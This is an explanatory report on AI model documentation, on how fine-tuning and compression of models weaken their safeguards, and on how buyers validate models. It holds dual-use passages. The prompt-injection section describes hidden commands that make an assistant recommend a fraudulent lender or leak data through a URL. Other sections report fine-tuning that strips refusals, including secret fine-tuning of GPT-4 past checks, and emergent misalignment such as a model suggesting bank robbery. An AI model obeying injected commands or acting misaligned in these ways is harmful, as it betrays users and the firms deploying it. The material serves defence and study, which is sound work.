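Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a card of one or two pages. At the time, people often discovered a model's faults only after its release. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. Her later research showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. The proposed card, which the team presented at a conference in January 2019, has nine sections:

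| Section | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, version, date, type of model, licence, contact |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses it rules out |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect the results |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why it chose those measures |
| Evaluation data | The data for the tests, and the reasons for choosing it |
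| Training data | The same for training, or at least the data's make-up if the details are secret |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests |

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report a model's results for each group and for combinations of groups. To explain why combinations matter, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company had hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men in factories. Similarly, a model could have good results for women overall and for Black people overall but poor results for Black women.

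One of the team's two example cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. The team recommended it for uses such as finding the smiling pictures in an album. They ruled out using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photos had judged only how a face looked. An employer hoping to measure job applicants' enthusiasm on video could reject the model after reading that restriction.

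The card gives error rates by age and gender. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It was also more likely to miss a real smile on a man than on a woman. In the card, the team also warned that they had no results by race or skin type.

The other example card, for a model that detects abusive comments, shows why a card needs a version number. The model's first version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The fifth did much better, so anyone who relied on the wrong version's card would have misjudged the model.

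### From model cards to system cards

A two-page card suits a model with one task, but a short list of results cannot cover a general-purpose model. Developers of the most capable models now publish much longer documents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compares documents from five of these developers. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported red-teaming by several outside organisations, and tests for biological risk, cyberattacks, deception and sycophancy. For Claude 4.5, Anthropic also covered reward hacking and the risks of letting the model act as an agent. Both companies call these documents "system cards", a fitting name because they also describe safeguards around the model. Google and xAI still use "model card".

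The extra pages are mostly for readers worried about severe risks such as hacking or biological weapons. The software firm could read every page and still not know how often the model gets a repayment charge wrong. A reported rate of false statements presented as fact is at best a hint of this. Mamirov and colleagues also found that many system cards are too general to act on, and that developers often change a model without updating its documents.

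### How complete the cards are

Most of this research uses Hugging Face, which calls the description of each model it hosts a "model card". Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) note in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that the site does not check what developers write in these cards.

In October 2022, fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 32,111 cards that existed. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation.

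Almost all popular models now have cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, 75.2% had safety-specific fields and 85% had an explicit licence. Only 21.2% had a usage policy, meaning the developer's rules on what people may do with its model.

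That last figure leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Including them would nearly double the figure, to about 40%. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen but does not mention it in the cards or licences.

A policy can also conflict with the licence. About 61% of the models had a permissive open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0, which lets people use a model for almost any purpose. If the developer also publishes a policy banning some purposes, a firm may not know which document to follow. Chae and colleagues think the licence often overrides the policy; whether a developer could enforce either is a separate question.

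Chae and colleagues counted safety-related keywords in each model card. A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts, and its developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards, for example, contained more of the keywords than Alibaba's cards for Qwen.

However, keyword counts are a weak measure of quality. "This model may produce biased output" contains a keyword but doesn't give an error rate or the affected group. Even "We did not test for bias" would count. A developer could score higher by repeating such warnings than by describing a careful test in everyday words. Liang and colleagues also used keywords to detect sections, so their percentages don't show whether the contents were useful.

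Mamirov and colleagues instead judged how detailed each part of 100 Hugging Face cards was. More than 90% of the cards included evaluation metrics, while only 15% of the cards in the 2022 data had an evaluation section. Cards may have improved, but the two teams also used different samples and definitions, so the difference does not measure progress. About 65% of the 100 cards mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

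Close readings of model cards have also found large gaps. Bhat and colleagues graded cards by hand against the nine original sections and concluded that most teams failed to provide meaningful and comprehensive documentation. Developers rarely explained how they had collected their data or what their test statistics meant. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 43 requirements, drawn mostly from ethics guidelines. The cards concentrated on the models' capabilities and reliability, and neglected fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. Ten cards are a small sample, but the larger studies also found that developers write less about a model's weaknesses.

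### AI bills of materials

Developers write model cards for people to read, while an AI bill of materials is a list that a computer can search of the models, datasets, licences and software in an AI product. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to check whether they depend on a component with a known flaw. If someone poisoned a public dataset and the poisoning was discovered, a bank with a bill of materials for each of its 60 models could find the affected ones in seconds, provided that the bills include the datasets.

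Many would not. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. Only 39% of the bills named a dataset. The researchers used a tool from the software security group OWASP, which gives points for the share of fields that have an entry:

| Category | Maximum points | Average share of fields present | Average points |
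|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

These averages add up to about 57 points, but the tool deducts points when important fields are missing, which brings the mean down to 54.3 out of 100.

Even that score overstates how informative the bills are, because the required fields include the name of the file format and a serial number, which were in every bill and give a buyer no information about the model's behaviour. Nearly all the bills contained a description of the model, but only 211, or 0.22%, had a meaningful one instead of placeholder text.

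On the other hand, the tool probably missed much of what developers had written. The researchers generated these bills from what the tool could extract, and it found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. Yet in Mamirov and colleagues' sample, about 60% of cards mentioned uses that the developer had ruled out. The 19.5% for model-card documentation is therefore better evidence of the tool's limits than of how little developers write.

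### Two rankings of leading developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, such as the sources of their training data and who tested a model before release. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

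Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies an average final score of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored below the average, at 32 and 26, although both release open-weight models.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but part of the drop came from harder questions. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new items and kept only nine unchanged. Some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025. The share of invited companies that agreed to prepare a report fell from 74% to 30%.

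Mamirov and colleagues got very different results. They had three language models read what a search tool found online and vote on whether each topic was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. Safety evaluations and severe risks, such as cyberattacks, made up 45% of the score. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each scored about 80%.

xAI came joint last in the Index but among the leaders in Mamirov and colleagues' ranking. The Index scored Grok 3, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI shared no information about that model's training data, its risks or the steps it took to reduce them. Mamirov and colleagues could draw on the newer card for Grok 4.1, in which xAI discussed dangerous uses and resistance to attacks. The Index also covers subjects that a safety document usually omits, such as the cost of training and the number of users. Microsoft, another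 leader in Mamirov and colleagues' ranking, had declined to take part in the Index.

Neither ranking measures how good or safe a model is. Mamirov and colleagues give four points out of 100 for information about hallucinations and three for information about uses the developer has ruled out. The bank needs both, but a developer could omit them and still score 93. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without this, a buyer can't tell whether a model scored well because it can solve the problems or because the questions were in its training data.

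### A card for the loan assistant

The developer's card covers only the model, so suppose the software firm writes one for the whole assistant. These invented entries would matter most to the bank:

| Entry | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Version | Developer's model of 3 March, firm's instructions of 10 April |
| Intended use | Written answers to existing customers' general questions about standard loans |
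| Uses ruled out | Approving or refusing loans, interpreting a customer's own contract, advising anyone whether to borrow |
| Results for standard loans | No wrong answers about charges in 3,000 test questions |
| Results for fixed-rate loans | 15 wrong answers about charges in 300 test questions |
| When these results no longer hold | The product sheets are out of date, the developer changes the model, or anyone edits the instructions |
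| Not tested | Customers with more than one loan |

If the firm reported only the combined error rate of 15 in 3,300, or about 0.45%, the bank would not see that every error concerned fixed-rate loans, where the rate was 5%. With separate results, the bank can send questions about those loans to its staff. Because the firm has ruled out using the assistant to approve loans, the bank can also reject a proposal to do so without running any tests. If the developer updates the model in June, the bank knows it needs new results.

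The bank can't decide from the card alone whether to launch the assistant, because the card doesn't show whether the 3,000 questions resemble those its customers ask, or whether the firm tested nine other versions before one passed.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that the people a model affects would read cards too. The customer who wants to repay her loan will probably never see this one. For her to benefit, the bank would have to state the relevant limit in the chat window, for example that the assistant cannot interpret her contract.

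### Better cards, or just more of them

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" for open-weight models. The developer would name any models that had influenced its own, for example by generating training data, and describe specific failures under realistic misuse instead of giving general warnings. Naming those models would help buyers look for traits passed on through generated data, but the developer would have to know where its data came from and be willing to disclose it.

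Mamirov and colleagues want developers to agree on 20 to 30 essential fields and publish them in machine-readable form. In the documents they studied, they found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about use. With standard fields, a bank could quickly compare the uses that ten developers had ruled out. However, a field can be filled in and still be useless, as with the placeholder descriptions in Erfan and colleagues' data.

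Language models could help write model cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested this on 48 models, using source material such as research papers and configuration files. About 54% of the generated cards were entirely correct, and a typical faulty card had one inaccurate section. The generated text matched the original cards less well in sections that called for judgement, such as caveats, which are among the most useful to a buyer. Results would probably be worse for the poorly documented models that most need help, because the models in the study were chosen for their long, detailed cards, and the research papers contributed most to the quality of the output.

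Automation works better for facts that software can record during training than for weaknesses, which can't be recorded until someone looks for them. Only 2% of the cards in Liang and colleagues' data had a section on environmental impact, but training tools appeared to have generated about 85% of those sections.

All these remedies produce more documentation, but it may not be more accurate. Even legal duties, which the EU and California impose mainly on developers of the largest models, cannot guarantee that a card is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity, and they doubted that standard formats would soon prevent misleading cards. A company may also engage in "safetywashing", publishing safety information that makes it look careful without making its model safer.

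Chae and colleagues discuss another objection, that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that firms building on AI models understand technical documents better than consumers do. This may be true of a large bank with its own engineers, but it is less convincing for a small shop adding a chatbot to its website.

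Some evidence suggests that people pay attention to model cards. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared them with 92 similar models. Weekly downloads of the 42 rose moderately. This suggests that a detailed card attracts users, but downloads don't show whether those users chose a more suitable model or used it more safely.

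A buyer can trust a claim more if somebody else can check it. Wan and colleagues count a test as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts behind it. But developers may train later models on published prompts, so the software firm could instead show its test questions to the bank in confidence. Suppose the bank picks 300 of the 3,000 questions about standard loans at random and asks them again. If the assistant really gets 1% of the 3,000 wrong, the bank has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The bank should also add its own questions, in case the firm chose easy ones.

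## What changes when others build on a model?

The software firm warned in the loan assistant's card that the test results would no longer hold if anyone edited the instructions or changed the model. Suppose the bank now wants the assistant to use a friendlier tone, move repayment dates, and run on a smaller model that costs less. The firm can do much of this without the original developer's help, but it needs to know which test results it can still use.

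### Six ways to change a model's behaviour

| Change | Example | What the developer's results still show | What the firm has to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ask for short, friendly replies | What the model is able to do | What it does under these instructions |
| Added documents | Search the bank's product sheets | How well it reads text in general | Answers based on the bank's real sheets |
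| Tools and permissions | Let it move a repayment date | Its skill with similar tools, if the developer tested any | Every action it can take, including unwanted ones |
| Fine-tuning | Train it on past conversations | How the original behaved, for comparison | Accuracy and safety, from the start |
| Compression | Store the parameters in less memory | Average skill, roughly | Safety and individual answers |
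| Combination | Add a second model to check replies | How each model performs alone | The two together |

New instructions can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its parameters. In the AlienChat case, the court traced obscene material to the developers' system prompts.

The developer's tests also tend to understate what a model can do once others build on it. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap improvements that others can make after training, such as asking a model to reason step by step or teaching it to use a web browser. Most raised benchmark scores more than using five times as much computation in training would have, and many raised them more than using twenty times as much would have. Even if a developer finds that its model cannot exploit a certain software flaw, a customer may be able to build an application that can.

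When a firm combines models, a flaw they share can go undetected. Suppose its assistant gives wrong answers about charges in 2% of conversations, and a second model catches nine in ten of them. Wrong answers would then get through in 0.2% of conversations. But if the second model checks replies against the same outdated product sheet the assistant uses, it will approve every mistake that came from that sheet. Testing each model alone would not reveal this.

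Compression usually means quantization, which stores each parameter with less precision. It can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its average score. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 50 of those 800 wrong but correctly answers 40 that it had previously missed. Its score falls by only one percentage point, although 9% of its results have changed. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

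Compression can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six small models with their baselines. In nine versions, the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used two popular methods that store four bits per parameter. The mildest compression barely affected refusals. None of the models had much more than 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

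Compressing a model can also increase bias. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that, after compression to three bits per parameter, 6% to 21% of the test items that had previously produced unbiased answers produced biased ones. A firm that compresses a model to save money therefore has to repeat the safety tests, even if the replies still read well.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

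Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as a question about how to poison someone. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early warning that fine-tuning can undo this training. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it respond to nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened refusals, though less.

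A September 2026 replication found a much larger effect. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on everyday instructions and answers from a public dataset. They then measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

| Method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training all parameters | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
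| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |

Training all the model's parameters on 100 examples also lowered its score on a general knowledge test, but only from 69% to 55%. Extra safety training beforehand did not help much. One version refused every harmful request before it was trained on the 100 examples and complied with 86% of them afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern.

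Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Their evidence is that copying the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model at the start of a reply restored about 97% of the original's preference for refusing over complying. The damage was also easy to repair. After the 100-example run, fine-tuning on ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to zero on the same test.

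Other replications found an effect in the same direction but of different sizes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested 150 saved copies of fine-tuned models. Training on either of two harmless public datasets always increased harmful compliance, but two runs that differed only in their random starting settings could produce models that complied with 73% and 82% of the test requests. When the researchers trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, harmful compliance rose much less, which suggests that the unfamiliar content or format of the new answers causes most of the increase.

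*SafeGene* (2026) reports a much milder average effect across five model families, with the attack success rate rising from 32% to 40%. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they cite earlier work that attributes much of the damage to aggressive training settings. Their 75% therefore shows what can happen but is a poor forecast for any particular model.

How safe a medical model appears can depend heavily on the test. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put 1,100 dangerous medical questions to 15 models. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, compared with 61.2% for a medical version called UltraMedical and 4.8% for another medical version. Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a consistent safety improvement in UltraMedical, and no significant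 overall benefit from medical fine-tuning. A hospital that read only one of these papers could reach the wrong conclusion about the model. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for checking and repairing fine-tuned models, uses several benchmarks for this reason.

Suppose the firm fine-tunes the loan assistant on 500 past conversations and retests only its answers about charges. Those answers have improved, so the firm launches the new version. The original model refused 95 of 100 requests for help with forging a payslip, but the new one refuses only 40. The firm would have to put the same harmful requests to both versions to find this out. If it trains several versions, it has to test the one it will use.

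### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

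Their control experiments help explain the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, notes that the answers in the two insecure-code datasets were identical and only the requests differed. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the change. It also mattered whether users had asked for flawed code.

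In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it beyond programming. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. Every set of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car-repair advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because reviewers are less likely to notice subtle errors.

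Giordani argues that this kind of training weakens earlier safety training, so the behaviour it had suppressed returns. In one test, a misaligned model assigned a harmful sentence roughly the same probability as the original text predictor did before its developer turned it into an assistant. But weakened safety training can hardly explain why Wang and colleagues also found strong misalignment when they started from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

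Wang and colleagues instead propose that models learn about many kinds of character during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. They compared internal activations before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar results for four open-weight models, where strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant pattern could be identified before any misaligned version existed. These interventions make the persona explanation the stronger of the two, though some erosion may happen as well.

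A few mistakes in a firm's training data will not necessarily cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the share of incorrect answers. Text written by people also seems less dangerous than examples generated by a model. In the four-model study, fine-tuning on human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated from the same material did.

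Like weakened refusals, the misalignment that insecure code had caused was easy to repair, and about 200 harmless examples removed it. But a firm that tests its assistant only on loans would not learn that the assistant needed repair, so its tests should also include questions on unrelated subjects.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the firm's instructions, the customer's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text. Developers train models to prioritize the firm's instructions, but the model has no strict barrier between instructions and documents it should only read. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the firm's software can exploit this by putting a command in a web page, email or file that the model will process.

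Suppose the assistant can search the web to compare loans. A dishonest broker adds a sentence to its web page in white letters on a white background, telling AI systems to recommend its loan. A person would see nothing unusual, but the assistant receives the hidden sentence with the rest of the page and may obey it. How much harm this can do depends on what the assistant may read and do:

| May read | May do | Possible result of a hidden command |
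|---|---|---|
| The bank's product sheets | Answer questions | A wrong answer, if an attacker can edit a sheet |
| Any web page | Answer questions | A recommendation for a fraudulent lender |
| Any web page and the customer's account | Answer questions and open web addresses | Private details sent to the attacker |
| Incoming emails and customer accounts | Send emails and move repayment dates | Private details sent to strangers, or missed payments |

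The third version can leak information even though it cannot send email. An attacker could use a hidden command to make it open a link to the attacker's website with the customer's balance in the URL. The most dangerous applications combine text from strangers, private information and a way to send that information out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft.

A model that resists most attacks reduces the risk, but a firm should not depend on it alone. If a model receives 2,000 hidden commands a month and ignores 99.5% of them, it will still follow about ten. Ordinary software outside the model can limit the damage. It can restrict each search to the logged-in customer's account, and have the customer confirm a new repayment date on a separate screen. The firm could also use a separate model to read web pages, give it no other permissions, and pass only a few specified facts,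 such as an interest rate, to the model that can act.

### What the original developer can still do

A developer that provides its model through an API keeps a good deal of control. It can write a usage policy that bans certain purposes, check who its customers are, and limit how much fine-tuning they can do. Barrett and colleagues also recommend staged release, which means giving a few users access before everyone else. After release, the developer can monitor how people use the service and close the accounts of those who break the rules.

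Suppose a group uses the model to write political articles under the names of invented journalists. If the developer notices a pattern in the group's requests, it can close the group's accounts. But articles already published may stay online, and the group can move to another model. The developer also can't tell from the number of accounts it closed how many other campaigns it missed.

Fine-tuning is harder to monitor. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used OpenAI's API to secretly train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, despite checks on the training data and on the model's inputs and outputs. The 100 ordinary examples that Guo and colleagues used would also have passed a search for harmful data. A developer that offers fine-tuning should therefore test the resulting model as well as inspect the data.

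Closer monitoring also reduces users' privacy. To detect a slow campaign, a developer might have to keep conversations for months, including those of the bank's customers.

### Why open-weight models are different

Most of these controls stop working once people can download a model's parameters. The developer has no accounts to close and cannot see what anyone asks the model. Users can also remove its safety training. Fraser and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers cheaply fine-tuned open-weight models on harmful examples. The models refused every unsafe instruction before this training but only about 1% afterwards.

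A developer can still forbid harmful uses, but its own licence may conflict with the ban. Chae and colleagues found that Apache 2.0 was the most common licence among the 500 popular models they studied. It gives everyone broad rights to use, change and share the work, and its complete list of conditions for sharing does not include a ban on, say, political persuasion. Licences that meet the Open Source Initiative's standard definition of open source cannot exclude particular fields of use. A campaign consultant could therefore argue that the licence overrides a separate policy against political persuasion.

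Even without this conflict, the policy might not bind the consultant. US courts have often declined to enforce terms that a website merely links to, when users had no clear notice of them. Some developers, including Meta with its Llama models, avoid this problem by putting the restrictions in the licence. But open-source licences rely on copyright, and Chae and colleagues doubt that copyright protects model parameters, because it requires a human author. A developer would also have to discover the violation, which is unlikely if the consultant runs the model on a private computer.

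Developers of open-weight models therefore have to do most of their safety work before release. They can filter the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and fine-tune the model themselves to see how easily its safeguards fail. They can also offer the model through an API for a few months before deciding whether to publish the weights.

### The case for openness

Open release also makes models easier to study. Guo and colleagues could copy activations between two versions of Llama only because they had the parameters. Wang and colleagues ran similar studies on GPT-4o, but they worked for the company that owned it. If every developer kept its parameters private, the public would depend much more on companies to investigate their own products.

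Openness can also give a bank more control. If it runs a model on its own computers, it need not send customers' questions outside the bank. The model changes only when the bank changes it, so test results stay valid for longer. Williams and colleagues add that a firm with access to the parameters may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own modifications.

An open-weight model also protects the bank from depending on one supplier. A developer that sells access can raise its price, withdraw an old version or close the bank's account by mistake. With a downloaded copy, the bank can keep the assistant running or hire another company to host it. But the bank must then handle security and maintenance that the developer would otherwise handle.

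These benefits are strongest for models that would add little to what criminals can already do. If a model is unusually good at hacking, the same freedom also helps attackers.

### Whom should the rules cover?

Williams and colleagues compare three ways for governments to deal with risky modifications:

| Option | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rules for those who modify models | A regulator can act against the organisation that made a dangerous change | Thousands more organisations to supervise, with small firms hit hardest |
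| Duties on the original developer | Fewer organisations to regulate | Developers may ban useful changes or watch customers too closely, and have little control over open-weight models |
| Guidance and existing liability law | No large new set of rules | Firms can ignore guidance, and courts usually act only after someone has suffered harm |

Direct rules could also demand more than some firms can do. The firm behind the loan assistant cannot inspect the original training data, so it may not recognise a risk that its changes make worse. The original developer cannot predict every change that thousands of customers might make. Liability law can deal with harms that nobody predicted, but a victim may struggle to prove which company caused them.

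Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. They would regulate modifiers directly only if serious harm continued, and only for models that the law already regulates. The rules would cover organisations that knowingly make a significant change to such a model's safeguards, or have other reason to believe they have created an unacceptable risk. These organisations would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable or under control.

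This caution was reasonable in March 2025, when Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of modifications causing harm. They thought this might be partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The AlienChat convictions came six months later and concerned system prompts rather than changes to the model's parameters.

However, the proposal may miss accidental damage. A firm that fine-tunes a model on 100 harmless examples can weaken its safeguards without knowing it, and has no obvious reason to suspect a problem. It also uses too little computing power to reach a threshold based on computation. A short set of safety tests after every fine-tuning run would work better in such cases, and the original developer could supply the tests with the model. If the firm had tested both versions of the loan assistant with the same 100 requests for forged payslips, it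 would have seen refusals fall from 95 to 40 before any customer used the new version.

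## How can a buyer control a model it did not make?

The firm behind the loan assistant can compare two versions of its model because it has access to both. The bank sees only the chat window and the documents the firm provides. It can't inspect the developer's training data or the firm's code, yet it has to answer to its customers and its regulator for what the assistant says. Any organisation that buys a model instead of training one is in a similar position.

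### What regulators expect

In SR 26-2, the US guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a vendor may keep its code, data or method secret, but they still expect banks to manage the risk. A bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and have its own staff or outsiders validate the model. It should then keep comparing the model's output with what happens. If the bank has a model customised, it should document and justify the adjustments. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so these expectations apply to a credit score that a bank buys but not to the loan assistant.

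Singapore's AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions cover generative AI. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will be accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even if another company developed or operates it. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists managing third-party risk as one of four key expectations.

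According to Mondaq, the more detailed 2025 draft of these guidelines called for institutions to test a model in their own use case, including with their own data, and to do "compensatory testing" where a vendor discloses too little. For example, if a developer doesn't say whether its training data covered fixed-rate loans, the bank can ask the assistant 300 questions about such loans and count the mistakes.

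India is especially firm about validation. Under its final guidance of December 2026, lenders should arrange independent validation even when the provider supplies a validation report or certificate, EconoTimes reports. This is sensible because the provider wants to make a sale and probably tested the model on other lenders' customers. But the guidance also covers rural co-operative banks, some of which may have nobody able to do the work. Several small banks could share the cost of an outside reviewer, though each would still need to test the model on some of its own customers' cases.

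The June draft, the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), went into more detail, some of which may have changed in the final text. Under the draft, the board's risk committee was to give every third-party model extra oversight, whatever its risk tier. Contracts were to require enough technical documentation for the lender to validate the model, and to allow audits by both the lender and its supervisor. If a provider disclosed too little about an AI model, the lender was to identify and reduce the resulting risks, for instance by limiting the model's use.

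### What if the supplier discloses too little?

ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, supported the aims of Singapore's draft but doubted that its members could carry out all of it. It was concerned that buyers have limited information about the training data of third-party models, and that vendors frequently change AI products without notice. It also asked MAS to define "inadequate" disclosure, since a bank needs to know when it must run compensatory tests.

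ASIFMA wants vendors to stay accountable for the parts they control, and to back their assurances with attestations and certificates. It also argues that a financial firm should not have to meet life cycle duties for AI that it did not buy, configure or manage, and that runs entirely on a supplier's systems. For example, a bank whose outside lawyers use AI to search old cases could hardly validate the lawyers' model.

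ASIFMA's members would have to do this work, so they have an interest in lighter duties. Their argument is strong for AI that a supplier uses in the background, but weaker for a product that a bank chooses and offers to its customers. A certificate might show that the developer checked its training data carefully, but not that the assistant reads this bank's product sheets correctly. The bank can test that without seeing any training data.

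### The Epic sepsis model

A Michigan hospital showed how much a buyer can learn from such a test. Epic, which sells patient-record software, offered hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

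Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was only 0.63.

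With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The alerts would have been most useful for the 183 flagged patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but these were only 7% of all sepsis cases.

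Timing explains much of the gap between the two sets of results. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis, because a later warning is of little use. When they included scores from up to three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, doctors may already have suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, and the model used such orders as an input. The two teams also defined sepsis differently, with Epic relying on billing codes and Wong and colleagues on clinical criteria.

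Epic objected that the study did not account for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. If Epic is right, hospitals have another reason not to rely on the vendor's figures.

Ross (2022) reported in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that Epic had since made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients' data before using it.

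Researchers continued to study the original version. Lyons and colleagues (2023) found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in a single network, so one hospital's result may be a poor guide to another's, even within the same network. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model did little better than guessing when they counted only predictions made before doctors began to act. These results don't show how well the new version works.

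Wong and colleagues did all of this without Epic's code. They needed the model's scores, the hospital's records of each patient's outcome, and a definition of sepsis that did not come from the vendor.

### When a model changes but its name does not

A test result is useful only while the model keeps behaving the same way. An application that uses an API specifies a model by name, but the model's developer decides what runs under that name. The developer can replace the model's parameters with newly trained ones, compress the existing ones, add a filter, or change the software and hardware that run the model.

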